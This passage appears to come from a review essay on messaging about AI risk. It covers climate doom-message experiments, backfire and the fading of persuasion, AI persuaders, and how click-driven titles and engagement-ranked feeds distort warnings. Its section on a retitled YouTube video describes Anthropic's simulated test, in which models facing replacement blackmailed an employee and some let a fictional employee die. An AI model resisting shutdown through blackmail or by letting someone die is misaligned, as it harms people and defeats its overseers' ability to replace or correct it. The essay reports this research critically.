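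Two interventions consistently increased effort. One presented climate action as a patriotic way to protect the country's way of life. The other was the message about nearby disasters, which had reduced tree planting in the main study, so time was probably part of the reason for that reduction. The doom text had no consistent benefit, so time alone does not explain why it failed to produce action. Cutler and colleagues excluded about 1,900 people who had missed more than a fifth of their choices, so the remaining sample was probably more diligent than the public.

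The two messages that increased effort both contained threats, so the result doesn't show that hope works better than fear. But both described a danger to the reader's own region or country, while the doom text described terrifying global dangers. That fits the health studies, where messages that stressed only severity had smaller effects than messages that stressed susceptibility.

The sharing measure also differs from what a campaign on YouTube or TikTok counts, because participants were asked whether they would share a practical tip about food, not the frightening text itself. The researchers did not follow the people who might have seen the shared tip. A message that slightly discourages each reader could still do some good if sharing brings it to many more people. Whether it does depends on what the new readers do, which share counts don't measure.

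Planting trees also differs from writing to legislators. Pasting an email written by ControlAI takes more effort than sharing a post but less than checking 480 numbers, and the sender may see it as a better response to a global danger. The result on policy support applies to AI more directly, since most AI campaigns seek laws. In the poll that Kestin and Soares cite, a sizeable minority of American voters did not agree with the statement on extinction. If AI doom messages work the way the climate text did, those people are the most likely to turn against regulation after hearing one, while also becoming more likely to share something about AI risk.

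### Do doom messages make people fatalistic?

The usual explanation for a result like the drop in tree planting is fatalism. *I have no future* (2025) argues that climate "doomism" produces despair, harms mental health and undermines action. Vlasceanu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who had just read about an enormous danger may have seen planting a few trees as futile, but they did not test this. Fatalism was not among the four outcomes. The doom group rated how helpless they felt before and after reading, but the control group did not, so the two groups' changes can't be compared.

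The evidence that doom messages cause fatalism about the climate is weak, and most of what people cite for it comes from surveys. Those surveys find fewer fatalists than the debate suggests. George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) found that 60% of Americans disagreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* found that only 9% thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects. That 9% is oddly low, since it is easier to give up on avoiding the worst effects than on doing anything at all. Wording and answer options probably explain much of the difference, so neither number is a good basis for an argument on its own.

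Pessimism is more common than fatalism, but the two beliefs differ. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,524 adults from March 2026. Someone who doubts governments will do enough may still believe they could, and may be angry enough to campaign, whereas a fatalist thinks campaigning is pointless.

A survey also can't show what made anyone fatalistic. People who have given up may be drawn to gloomy articles, or living through a flood may cause both the fatalism and the reading. The same problem limits *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 418 people in Britain about ten emotions. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Helplessness, the emotion closest to fatalism, did not predict policy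 support, action or belief in climate change. These results give at least some reason to doubt that fear in itself makes people give up, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether frightening people would increase their support.

Experiments can answer the question if researchers measure fatalism after people see the message. The clearest example, *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, is about a different threat. People who read a fatalistic message about the virus became more fatalistic, and people who read an optimistic one became less so. The optimistic message also increased support for measures against the virus. The fatalistic one had no overall effect on support, because some readers became more fatalistic and so supported the measures less, while others seem to have resisted the message and supported them more.

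This shows that a message can create fatalism, but the message was itself fatalistic, which makes it a stronger treatment than a frightening description of a danger that people might still prevent. The AI equivalent would be a video claiming that superintelligence will kill everyone and that nobody can stop it. A video that makes the danger sound just as terrible but leaves open the possibility of a ban might have a different effect, which this experiment didn't measure.

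Experiments on frightening climate messages mostly measured beliefs and behaviour that fatalism should affect, rather than fatalism itself. *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) describes work by Brandi Morris and colleagues, who gave people climate appeals with different endings. The pessimistic ending seemed to engage people more than the optimistic one. *Narratives of hope and concern*, a 2025 study with about 880 participants, varied whether a fictional climate scientist sounded pessimistic, optimistic or neutral. His tone made no significant difference to how credible people found him, how risky they thought climate change was or how willing they were to act. *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* reports two experiments, with 154 and 368 people, in which readers of a high-threat message were no more motivated,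 avoidant or in denial than readers of a low-threat one.

One proposed explanation for that last result is that people have already seen so many doom messages that another makes little difference. If so, the first few might have had an effect that experimenters can no longer detect. Climate results would also be a poor guide to AI, because many people are still hearing the idea that AI could cause human extinction for the first time.

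A newer experiment did find a drawback to doom messages, though its evidence is indirect. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed with ordinary climate headlines, doom headlines and unrelated ones. Participants rated the doom headlines as more manipulative than the ordinary ones (4.40 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). For each extra point of manipulation they perceived in the doom headlines, their intention to act for the environment was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider doom messages.

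But everyone in the experiment saw both kinds of headline, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen doom headlines. People who already distrust climate campaigns could easily rate such headlines as manipulative and also plan to do little.

The experiment contains a better test. Half of the participants first watched a short video explaining how headlines manipulate emotions. They rated the doom headlines 5.34 for manipulativeness, almost a point higher than the other group did. If seeing a headline as manipulative makes people less willing to act, their intentions to act should have fallen by about 0.12. Their intentions were 3.32, compared with 3.28 in the other group. In the feed, however, those who watched the video shared fewer doom headlines and disliked or flagged more of them, so a campaign that relies on sharing would lose some shares if its audience learned to spot the technique.

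Nearly all of these experiments measured people once, within minutes of a single message. Few address Chapman and colleagues' worry that a steady supply of bad news might wear people down. Christofer Skurka, Jessica Myrick and Yin Yang studied repeated exposure. Penn State's *Doom and gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* (2023) reports that people who saw threatening climate news day after day became more afraid, but that the news may also have encouraged them to think about what society could do. This suggests they were not giving up, at least over the short period the researchers observed.

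Two trials should provide more evidence. *Wired to fail* (2026) is a trial planned for spring 2026 that would randomly assign people to read one of three texts and then measure their climate fatalism directly. One text presents climate inaction as a natural result of human psychology, another is about successful climate movements, and the third is unrelated. In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered an experiment with a representative sample of Americans on what people believe about the long-term future, including the effects of climate change. They expect it to run until January 2027.

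## Backfire and fading: what happens to opinion after a persuasive message

In the 63-country climate experiment, people who doubted climate change supported climate policy less after reading the doom text. A decade ago, many political scientists would have expected this because they thought that arguing with people often hardens their views. Their best-known evidence was a small experiment about the Iraq war, but larger experiments have since found that people usually move towards the message they see. The more common problem for campaigns is that people then return towards their earlier views.

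### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. The speech could suggest that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. A randomly chosen group read a version that also reported the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among everyone else, 13% agreed with the correction included and 22% without it.

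Their explanation was that people argue against unwelcome facts in their heads, and that those who argue hard enough may end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with.

The result rested on 33 conservatives. A few months later, Nyhan and Reifler ran another version with a simpler article and question, and this time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. Backfire appeared in two of their five experiments, according to *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021). News coverage focused on those two, and ABC News told its audience that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to fit. Nyhan now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice".

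He changed his mind mainly because other researchers looked for the effect and couldn't find it. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 partisan issues where backfire seemed most likely. Participants saw misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction, and no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier version of the study, with 36 issues, found one case of backfire (Poynter, 2016). It was again about weapons in Iraq, and it disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply.

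Correcting a fact is easier than changing an opinion, though, and advocates mostly want to change opinions. Nyhan points out that people often accept a corrected fact and keep their view anyway, by blaming someone else for the fact or distrusting whoever supplied it. A viewer who learns from a video that leading AI researchers fear human extinction could conclude that AI researchers are self-important.

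Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, measured attitudes as well as beliefs in three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control in June 2016, about ten days after the Orlando mass shooting. They knew from an earlier survey who wanted stricter laws. Each person saw graphs suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. Neither supporters nor opponents of stricter laws shifted their views against the evidence they saw, and the results were the same in the other two experiments.

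Guess and Coppock caution that this doesn't rule out backfire in a few individuals. A group's average can move in the intended direction even if a few members move the opposite way, and no experiment of this kind can identify them. Only when the average itself moves the wrong way is it certain that at least some members backfired. An angry commenter under an AI video could be one of those few whom the average hides.

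### Parallel persuasion

Alexander Coppock studied whether opposing groups differ in how far persuasive messages move them. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock 2016) used 20 survey experiments and reported what became his best-known finding, that messages have small effects in the intended direction and that these effects are similar across groups. In his later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, he found that people across a wide range of experiments updated their views in the direction of the evidence by about the same amount, whatever they had thought beforehand.

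If a warning about AI raises concern by four points among both sceptics and people who already worry, the gap between the two groups stays the same. The rise among sceptics should reassure a campaigner who is afraid to show them the warning, but the warning won't bring the two sides closer together.

The climate doom text may be an exception, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the rule. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* that the messages' effects on Americans' attitudes varied little between the parties.

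### When people do push back

Defenders of the backfire effect reasonably replied to these findings that people may harden their views only on issues they care about deeply, and few people care deeply about the minimum wage. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this by asking participants which issue mattered most to them and having the language model GPT-3 write arguments against each person's position on it.

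In Velez and Liu's experiments, ordinary paragraph-long counter-arguments slightly weakened participants' attitudes, even on the issues they cared about most. They then had a language model write harsh attacks on the same positions, and in two experiments these attacks strengthened participants' attitudes. The attacks also made participants more ready to defend their position in one of those experiments but not the other.

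Insults therefore seem to harden people's views in a way that disagreement alone does not. An AI campaigner who explains why a ban on superintelligence is needed probably won't entrench people who oppose one. Calling those people fools or accomplices to murder is closer to the messages that hardened views, and clips with that tone may also get high engagement in social media feeds.

Researchers can detect this kind of resistance even when opinion doesn't change. The communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen published the standard method in 2005. Participants rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they thought while reading it. Coders then count the thoughts that argue against the message. Dillard and Shen found that anger and counter-arguments were so closely linked that a single measure combining them fitted the data best.

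*The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024), an online experiment in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, varied how threatening a climate message was and whether it appealed to individuals or for a policy. More threatening messages made people more afraid. Compared with appeals for policy, appeals to individuals made people feel that their freedom was more threatened and increased their reactance. The researchers found no sign that a more threatening message strengthened these effects.

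The result suggests that a campaigner can avoid sounding bossy without playing down the danger. AI campaigns have an advantage because most of them want laws that restrict companies rather than the audience. A campaign that told people to stop using chatbots would lose that advantage. Asking people to write to a legislator falls between the two kinds of appeal, since it asks an individual to do something about a policy. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, a guide from the University of Hamburg, advises communicators to give a meaningful reason for each request and to stress benefits over restrictions.

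### Do dire warnings make believers in a just world more sceptical?

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), the study that campaigners cite most often against doom messages, argued that many people need to believe that the world is fair and orderly. A catastrophe that ruins innocent people contradicts that belief, so they protect it by doubting the catastrophe.

In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world. Among the strong believers, dire messages reduced scepticism about global warming when they offered a solution and increased it when they didn't. In the same researchers' second experiment, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences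 before watching two short videos about the dangers of warming. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Those given the first kind ended up 29% more sceptical.

The original studies had 142 people in total, and splitting 45 people into two groups leaves about 22 in each. Ten years later, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) called those studies underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer, and proposed new ones with 6,860 people. Both original researchers, Willer and Feinberg, were co-authors.

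Both also worked on the American study of much-cited climate messages. Its five replications, with 3,216 people, produced only limited evidence for three highly cited strategies. In the main experiment, with 13,544 people, six of the ten most-cited strategies shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points. These results are for famous climate messages in general, not for believers in a just world, but they are a reason to distrust small, striking findings from this period.

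Other tests of frightening climate messages have mostly found that the extra fear makes no difference. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a threatening message had made young people see more risk and want to become activists. With the same materials and a similar sample, neither effect appeared. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, some of the 10,527 participants read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. Both messages corrected misperceptions, and the crisis statement had no additional effect. Both also worked better on people with right-leaning views and people who trusted climate scientists less, the groups in which someone who believes in backfire would have expected it.

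For AI, the best-supported idea in *Apocalypse Soon?* is that a warning works better when it comes with a solution, which health studies support independently. The claim that messages of doom drive away people who believe in a just world has too little evidence behind it to guide a campaign.

### Who is speaking

Even when an argument persuades Democrats and Republicans equally, the gap between them can grow because people also react to the speaker. In a hypothetical example, a Democratic senator argues for testing AI models before release. The argument alone raises support by four points in both parties, but her name adds five points among Democrats and subtracts five among Republicans. Support therefore rises nine points among Democrats and falls one point among Republicans. A pollster who saw such a result might well blame the argument for the backfire among Republicans, when the senator's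 name caused it.

Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from those of a separate group of studies in which party cues, such as news that a party backs a policy, moved that party's supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Their own participants saw graphs from a fictitious academic article, with no party cues. Coppock's experiments also left out group cues.

But cues don't seem to stop arguments from working. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand in which people read a persuasive message and learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed its position. The message persuaded them almost as much as it would have without that information. As in the invented example, the argument and the cue seem to have separate effects that add together.

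In April 2011 Barack Obama published his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan thinks false beliefs last because people see a correction once or never, while politicians they trust keep repeating the claim. He advises communicators to keep partisan cues out of factual disputes and to prevent positions from becoming markers of group identity. This advice may be worth following for AI risk because the issue is still new to most people.

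### How quickly the effect fades

The Obama case shows an effect disappearing in a noisy real-world setting. Experiments show how much of an effect lasts when nobody tries to reinforce it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The persuaders were AI systems, members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

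In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the proposals once more:

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

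At follow-up, the AI systems' effect had fallen to about a seventh of its original size and the human persuaders' effect to about a twentieth, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so dropout probably doesn't explain the difference.

Effects on actions faded in the same way. In another of their experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Right after a conversation, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When they got a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

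Two measurements can't show how the effect faded in between. A smaller test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a rough idea. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This improved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60% of the original. The later figure could easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, so the share that survived is very uncertain. Coppock described the effects in his experiments as durable, and part of the disagreement may be due to how long researchers wait before asking again.

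### The gap between a survey and ordinary life

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested how persuasion works when it competes with everything else people are doing. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly chose some of the voters to have a chatbot that, for eight weeks, argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in a survey with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

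The eight weeks of unannounced persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the equivalent shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard about it, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Even among people who did hear an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The people the chatbot was supposed to persuade were also more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

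The comparison also favors the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect minutes afterwards, while many people in the other group had last seen an argument weeks before. In that group, the effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the final 24 hours and 0.059 among those with an opening in the final week. These people weren't randomly selected, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is consistent with decay. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 after ten months, not far from the effect of the unannounced persuasion.

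### One short video, or many

A short video is unlikely to do better than a 14-minute conversation with a persuader who answers objections. Suppose it does as well as the best of the much-cited climate messages and raises support for AI regulation by 4 points. If that effect fades as it did after the AI conversations, about 0.6 points will remain after ten months. On a 0-to-100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, an experiment would need roughly 28,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. A campaign that surveys a few hundred viewers would almost certainly miss it.

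Repetition could, in theory, make up for decay. If each video adds 4 points and viewers still have 60% of the effect after three weeks, someone who sees one every three weeks will eventually stay between 6 and 10 points above where they started. That assumes the tenth video persuades as well as the first, which the eight-week experiment gives reason to doubt. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for basic income received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest (1.87 against 0.78 on average), but their attitudes moved no further. The weekly surveys showed no build-up either. Those arguments were brief asides in conversations about something else, with a median of 54 words per conversation, so the effects of full-length videos could still add up, but these experiments didn't test that.

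Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ much more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person, so reach can matter more than craft for mass persuasion. That favours paying popular creators over polishing a script, provided viewers stay for the part about AI. A letter to a legislator still counts after the writer has lost interest, so a campaign should ask for it in the video rather than in an email a month later.

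## A retitled video: how choosing words for clicks changes a warning

Drew Spartz, who warns about AI on his YouTube channel Species, told content creators in Berkeley, California, that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views, he said. The video was about an experiment in which a chatbot made by Anthropic suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that he took the new word from a detail he found buried in Anthropic's research paper.

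Anthropic published the paper in June 2025. Its researchers tested 16 leading models, some from rival companies, in simulated offices, mostly to see whether a model facing replacement would blackmail an employee to prevent it. In a more extreme test, a model could let an employee die, and several models usually did. The employee was fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the test was contrived. The detail behind the new title was real but a minor part of the paper.

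"Murder" is not an absurd word for what the models did. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in a commentary for the website Lawfare, also wrote that the models were willing to attempt murder, although the summary above his text uses the milder phrase "let them die". But someone who sees only a video's title doesn't learn that the victim was fictional or that the researchers had built the situation to tempt the model.

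Spartz's list of sources for the video, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, still has the milder word, "Blackmailed", in its title. The claim that a model "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee" appears sixteen seconds into the video, and the list cites a Newsweek article for it, not Anthropic's paper. The rest of the video is closer to the paper's proportions. Four of the six statements that give rates are about blackmail, and two are about letting the employee die.

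We can't tell from Spartz's story how much the word mattered. He compared the video's performance before and after the title changed, and a video can take off late for other reasons, such as news coverage or a mention on a bigger channel. YouTube lets creators show different titles to different people at the same time, which is a fairer test. Still, his explanation is plausible given how platforms recommend videos.

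### How a title becomes reach

YouTube first shows a video's title and thumbnail (a small preview picture) to a limited number of people. Each showing is called an impression. Some people click, and YouTube records how long they watch. If enough people click and keep watching, YouTube recommends the video to more people, and the cycle repeats.

Other platforms also rank content by the engagement they expect. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including retweeting, replying and staying for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

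An invented example shows how a small difference can grow. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100,000 times and then gives it 20 new impressions for every view. Title A has a click-through rate of 4.5% and Title B a rate of 5.5%:

| | Title A | Title B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in round 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Views in round 1 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Impressions in round 2 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Impressions in round 20 | 13,500 | 612,000 |
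| Total views after 20 rounds | 39,500 | 315,000 |

One extra click per hundred impressions produces eight times as many views. Under Title A, each impression leads to 0.9 new ones (4.5% of 20), so every round is smaller than the last and the video stops spreading. Under Title B, each impression leads to 1.1 new ones, so every round is bigger. A new title can therefore keep a video spreading if it raises this number from just below one to just above it. Real growth would slow as the video ran out of people interested in the subject.

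Watch time affects how many new impressions each view brings. If Title B disappointed viewers and they left early, so that each view brought only 15 new impressions, the video would finish with about 31,000 views, fewer than with Title A. Creators therefore have a reason to avoid titles that their videos don't live up to. But a misleading title doesn't reduce views in this way if the people it attracts enjoy the video and stay.

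The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours started making videos about AI risk in 2025. Its team called repeated testing of titles and thumbnails "crucial" to the success of the first video, about a scenario called AI 2027. The second, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had a higher click-through rate, and people watched more of it on average (35% against 29%), but it had only 2.7 million views when the first had 8.9 million. The first had been out three months longer, and people shared it more outside YouTube. The team also concluded that attention-grabbing words such as "dark reign" don't necessarily do better.

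### Which words win clicks

The best evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, a news website known for its headlines. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story, chose a few, and showed them to different readers at random. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine a rape at work and a boss who tried to silence them was clicked in 0.92% of impressions. Another headline for the same story, which asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes, was clicked in 0.21%.

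*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 headline versions and more than 370 million impressions. In the 12,448 experiments that compared different headlines, each additional negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

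The 2.3% gain is relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. A gain that small can still matter if impressions compound. In the invented example, it would give Title A about 19% more views after 20 rounds.

Robertson and colleagues also counted words linked to particular emotions, and expected fear and anger words to attract clicks. But when the proportion of fear words in a headline rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a click fell by 0.7%. Sadness words raised the odds by 0.7%, joy words lowered them by 0.9%, and anger words had no clear effect. Headlines can therefore gain clicks from negative words in general without gaining them from frightening ones.

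It doesn't explain Spartz's result either. "Blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words, so replacing one with the other doesn't increase the number of negative words. "Murder" may have worked because it was more surprising or raised the stakes, but the word counts can't distinguish these explanations.

One possible reason fear didn't help is that clicks are private. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people share content partly to show others who they are, so the emotions behind sharing may differ from those behind reading. That would fit the 63-country climate experiment, where the doom text did best on sharing. Upworthy's readers may also have been unusual, because the website marketed itself as a source of positive news.

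Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a caching problem had probably spoiled the randomization in 22% of the tests. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, studied 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that negativity and language that brings group identities to mind each add to a headline's appeal. This gives AI campaigners an incentive to name an enemy, which could win clicks but tie the issue to one political side. Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks than its early ones, so a style that works at first may become less effective.

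### What feeds amplify

Titles compete in feeds that select for engagement. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied which tweets this selection favors, using 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about every tweet without saying which feed it came from.

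The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's selection, people felt worse about their political opponents.

Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (−0.18). High engagement with a political warning is therefore poor evidence that its audience wanted to see it. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, it was less angry. Much of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side, while hostility towards the other side stayed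 about the same.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and Twitter has since become X and changed its algorithm. More recent audits have found similar patterns. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarizing and political content than the feed of accounts a user follows.

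For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 Americans in 2024. Posts from accounts the participants followed tended to express the participants' own values, but posts the algorithm promoted tended to express values they ranked low. One possible explanation is that people reply to posts they object to. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so posts likely to draw angry replies could spread further than posts likely to draw likes. Epstein and colleagues had engagement data from only 149 participants and describe this explanation as untested.

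If this is right, a warning about AI can reach more people by annoying those it most needs to persuade. Its creator would see its reach grow and have little reason to suspect a problem. Whether such feeds also change people's politics over time is a separate question. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms did not significantly affect dislike between political groups after periods of two weeks to three months.

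### What people pass on

A warning also changes when viewers describe it to others. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied this with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six articles about the benefits and dangers of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and then talked about it with the second person, who talked about it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

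Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 points. The second person's conversation included 13 of them, and 3 reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new points, two of which also reached the end.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. By the tenth person, about 24% of the alarming statements remained but only 11% of the reassuring ones, according to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data. People said fewer alarming things as the chain went on, but these made up a growing share of what they said. People who thought the chemical more dangerous were more likely to drop the reassuring parts, and listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard.

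The researchers then simulated longer chains on a computer. A balanced message became alarming when passed among worried people and reassuring when passed among unworried people. An AI warning that circulates among sceptics might therefore turn into a story about hysterical activists. The evidence for this shift comes only from the simulation, because the real conversations did not separate worried people from unworried people.

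Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the idea with written messages and 154 participants on two topics: nuclear power, which people tend to dread as uncontrollable and catastrophic, and food additives. The first readers saw articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Over the whole chain, 74% of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share grew significantly along the chain only for nuclear power, but the difference between the two trends was not significant, which is unsurprising with seven chains per topic.

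Jagiello and Hills also let some people in the sixth position read the original balanced articles. These people distorted fewer statements, but the share of negative statements in their messages about nuclear power was not significantly lower. People who already knew more about a subject passed on less negativity. The same drift toward negativity seems likely for AI catastrophe, because it resembles nuclear power more than food additives and most people know little about it. Neither experiment tested this.

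### Accuracy, proportion and the missing remedy

In the retelling experiments, information became less accurate as people passed it on, but none of the click studies measured accuracy. The claim that choosing titles by clicks makes warnings less accurate is therefore an inference from a selection effect. Suppose a campaigner writes 25 honest titles, some of which overstate the danger a little, and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. If overstatement attracts even slightly more clicks, the winner is more likely to overstate the danger than a title picked at random, although the campaigner never set out to exaggerate. Testing more titles strengthens the effect. Click-through rates don't measure accuracy, so someone has to check it separately.

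The evidence about proportion is stronger. Negative headlines win clicks in randomized tests, Twitter's algorithm promoted anxious and angry posts, and reassuring statements disappear fastest in conversation. These results concern other subjects, but in each case the alarming parts of a message had an advantage. The retitled video follows the same pattern, since its new title replaced Anthropic's main finding about blackmail with a rarer and worse one.

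Most people see only the title. In the invented example, Title B earns 5.7 million impressions and 315,000 views, so about 5.4 million impressions end with the title. A careful explanation inside the video doesn't correct what the title suggested to people who never click. We don't know how seeing only the title affects their opinions.

Optimization can also change which subjects a creator covers. Spartz has since moved from news about the AI industry to stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He didn't say that view counts drove the decision, but Milli and colleagues warn that feeds may change what people produce as well as what they see.

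None of the researchers tested whether selection by clicks removes efficacy information, but there is a practical reason to expect it, since a title has room for only a few words and remedies usually come later. In Spartz's video, the finding that instructing the models not to cause harm cut blackmail from 96% to 37% comes more than five minutes in. His list of sources runs to 13 minutes and 24 seconds. If people watched about a third of the video, as they did with 80,000 Hours' videos, the average viewer would have left before hearing that finding, though people usually watch a larger share of shorter videos.

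A clickable title can still include the remedy. ControlAI worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". That title has a threat, an easy action and a promise that the action might work, which is almost a complete fear appeal. It keeps the efficacy information but loses some accuracy, because it promises far more than anyone can know about the effect of a 17-second action.

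A campaigner could compare titles with and without a remedy by counting the letters that viewers send afterwards instead of the clicks. 80,000 Hours was not yet doing this at the end of 2025. Its team had refined titles for weeks after each launch, but it wrote that it wanted viewers to act on what they had learned and wasn't sure what they should do.

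## What reading or hearing about AI catastrophe does to opinion

Campaigners want to know whether a video changes what viewers think, as well as whether it moves them to act. Counting letters would measure only the second. Researchers have started to test whether warnings about AI catastrophe change opinions, mostly by paying people to read or watch one and questioning them immediately afterwards.

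### Headlines about catastrophe

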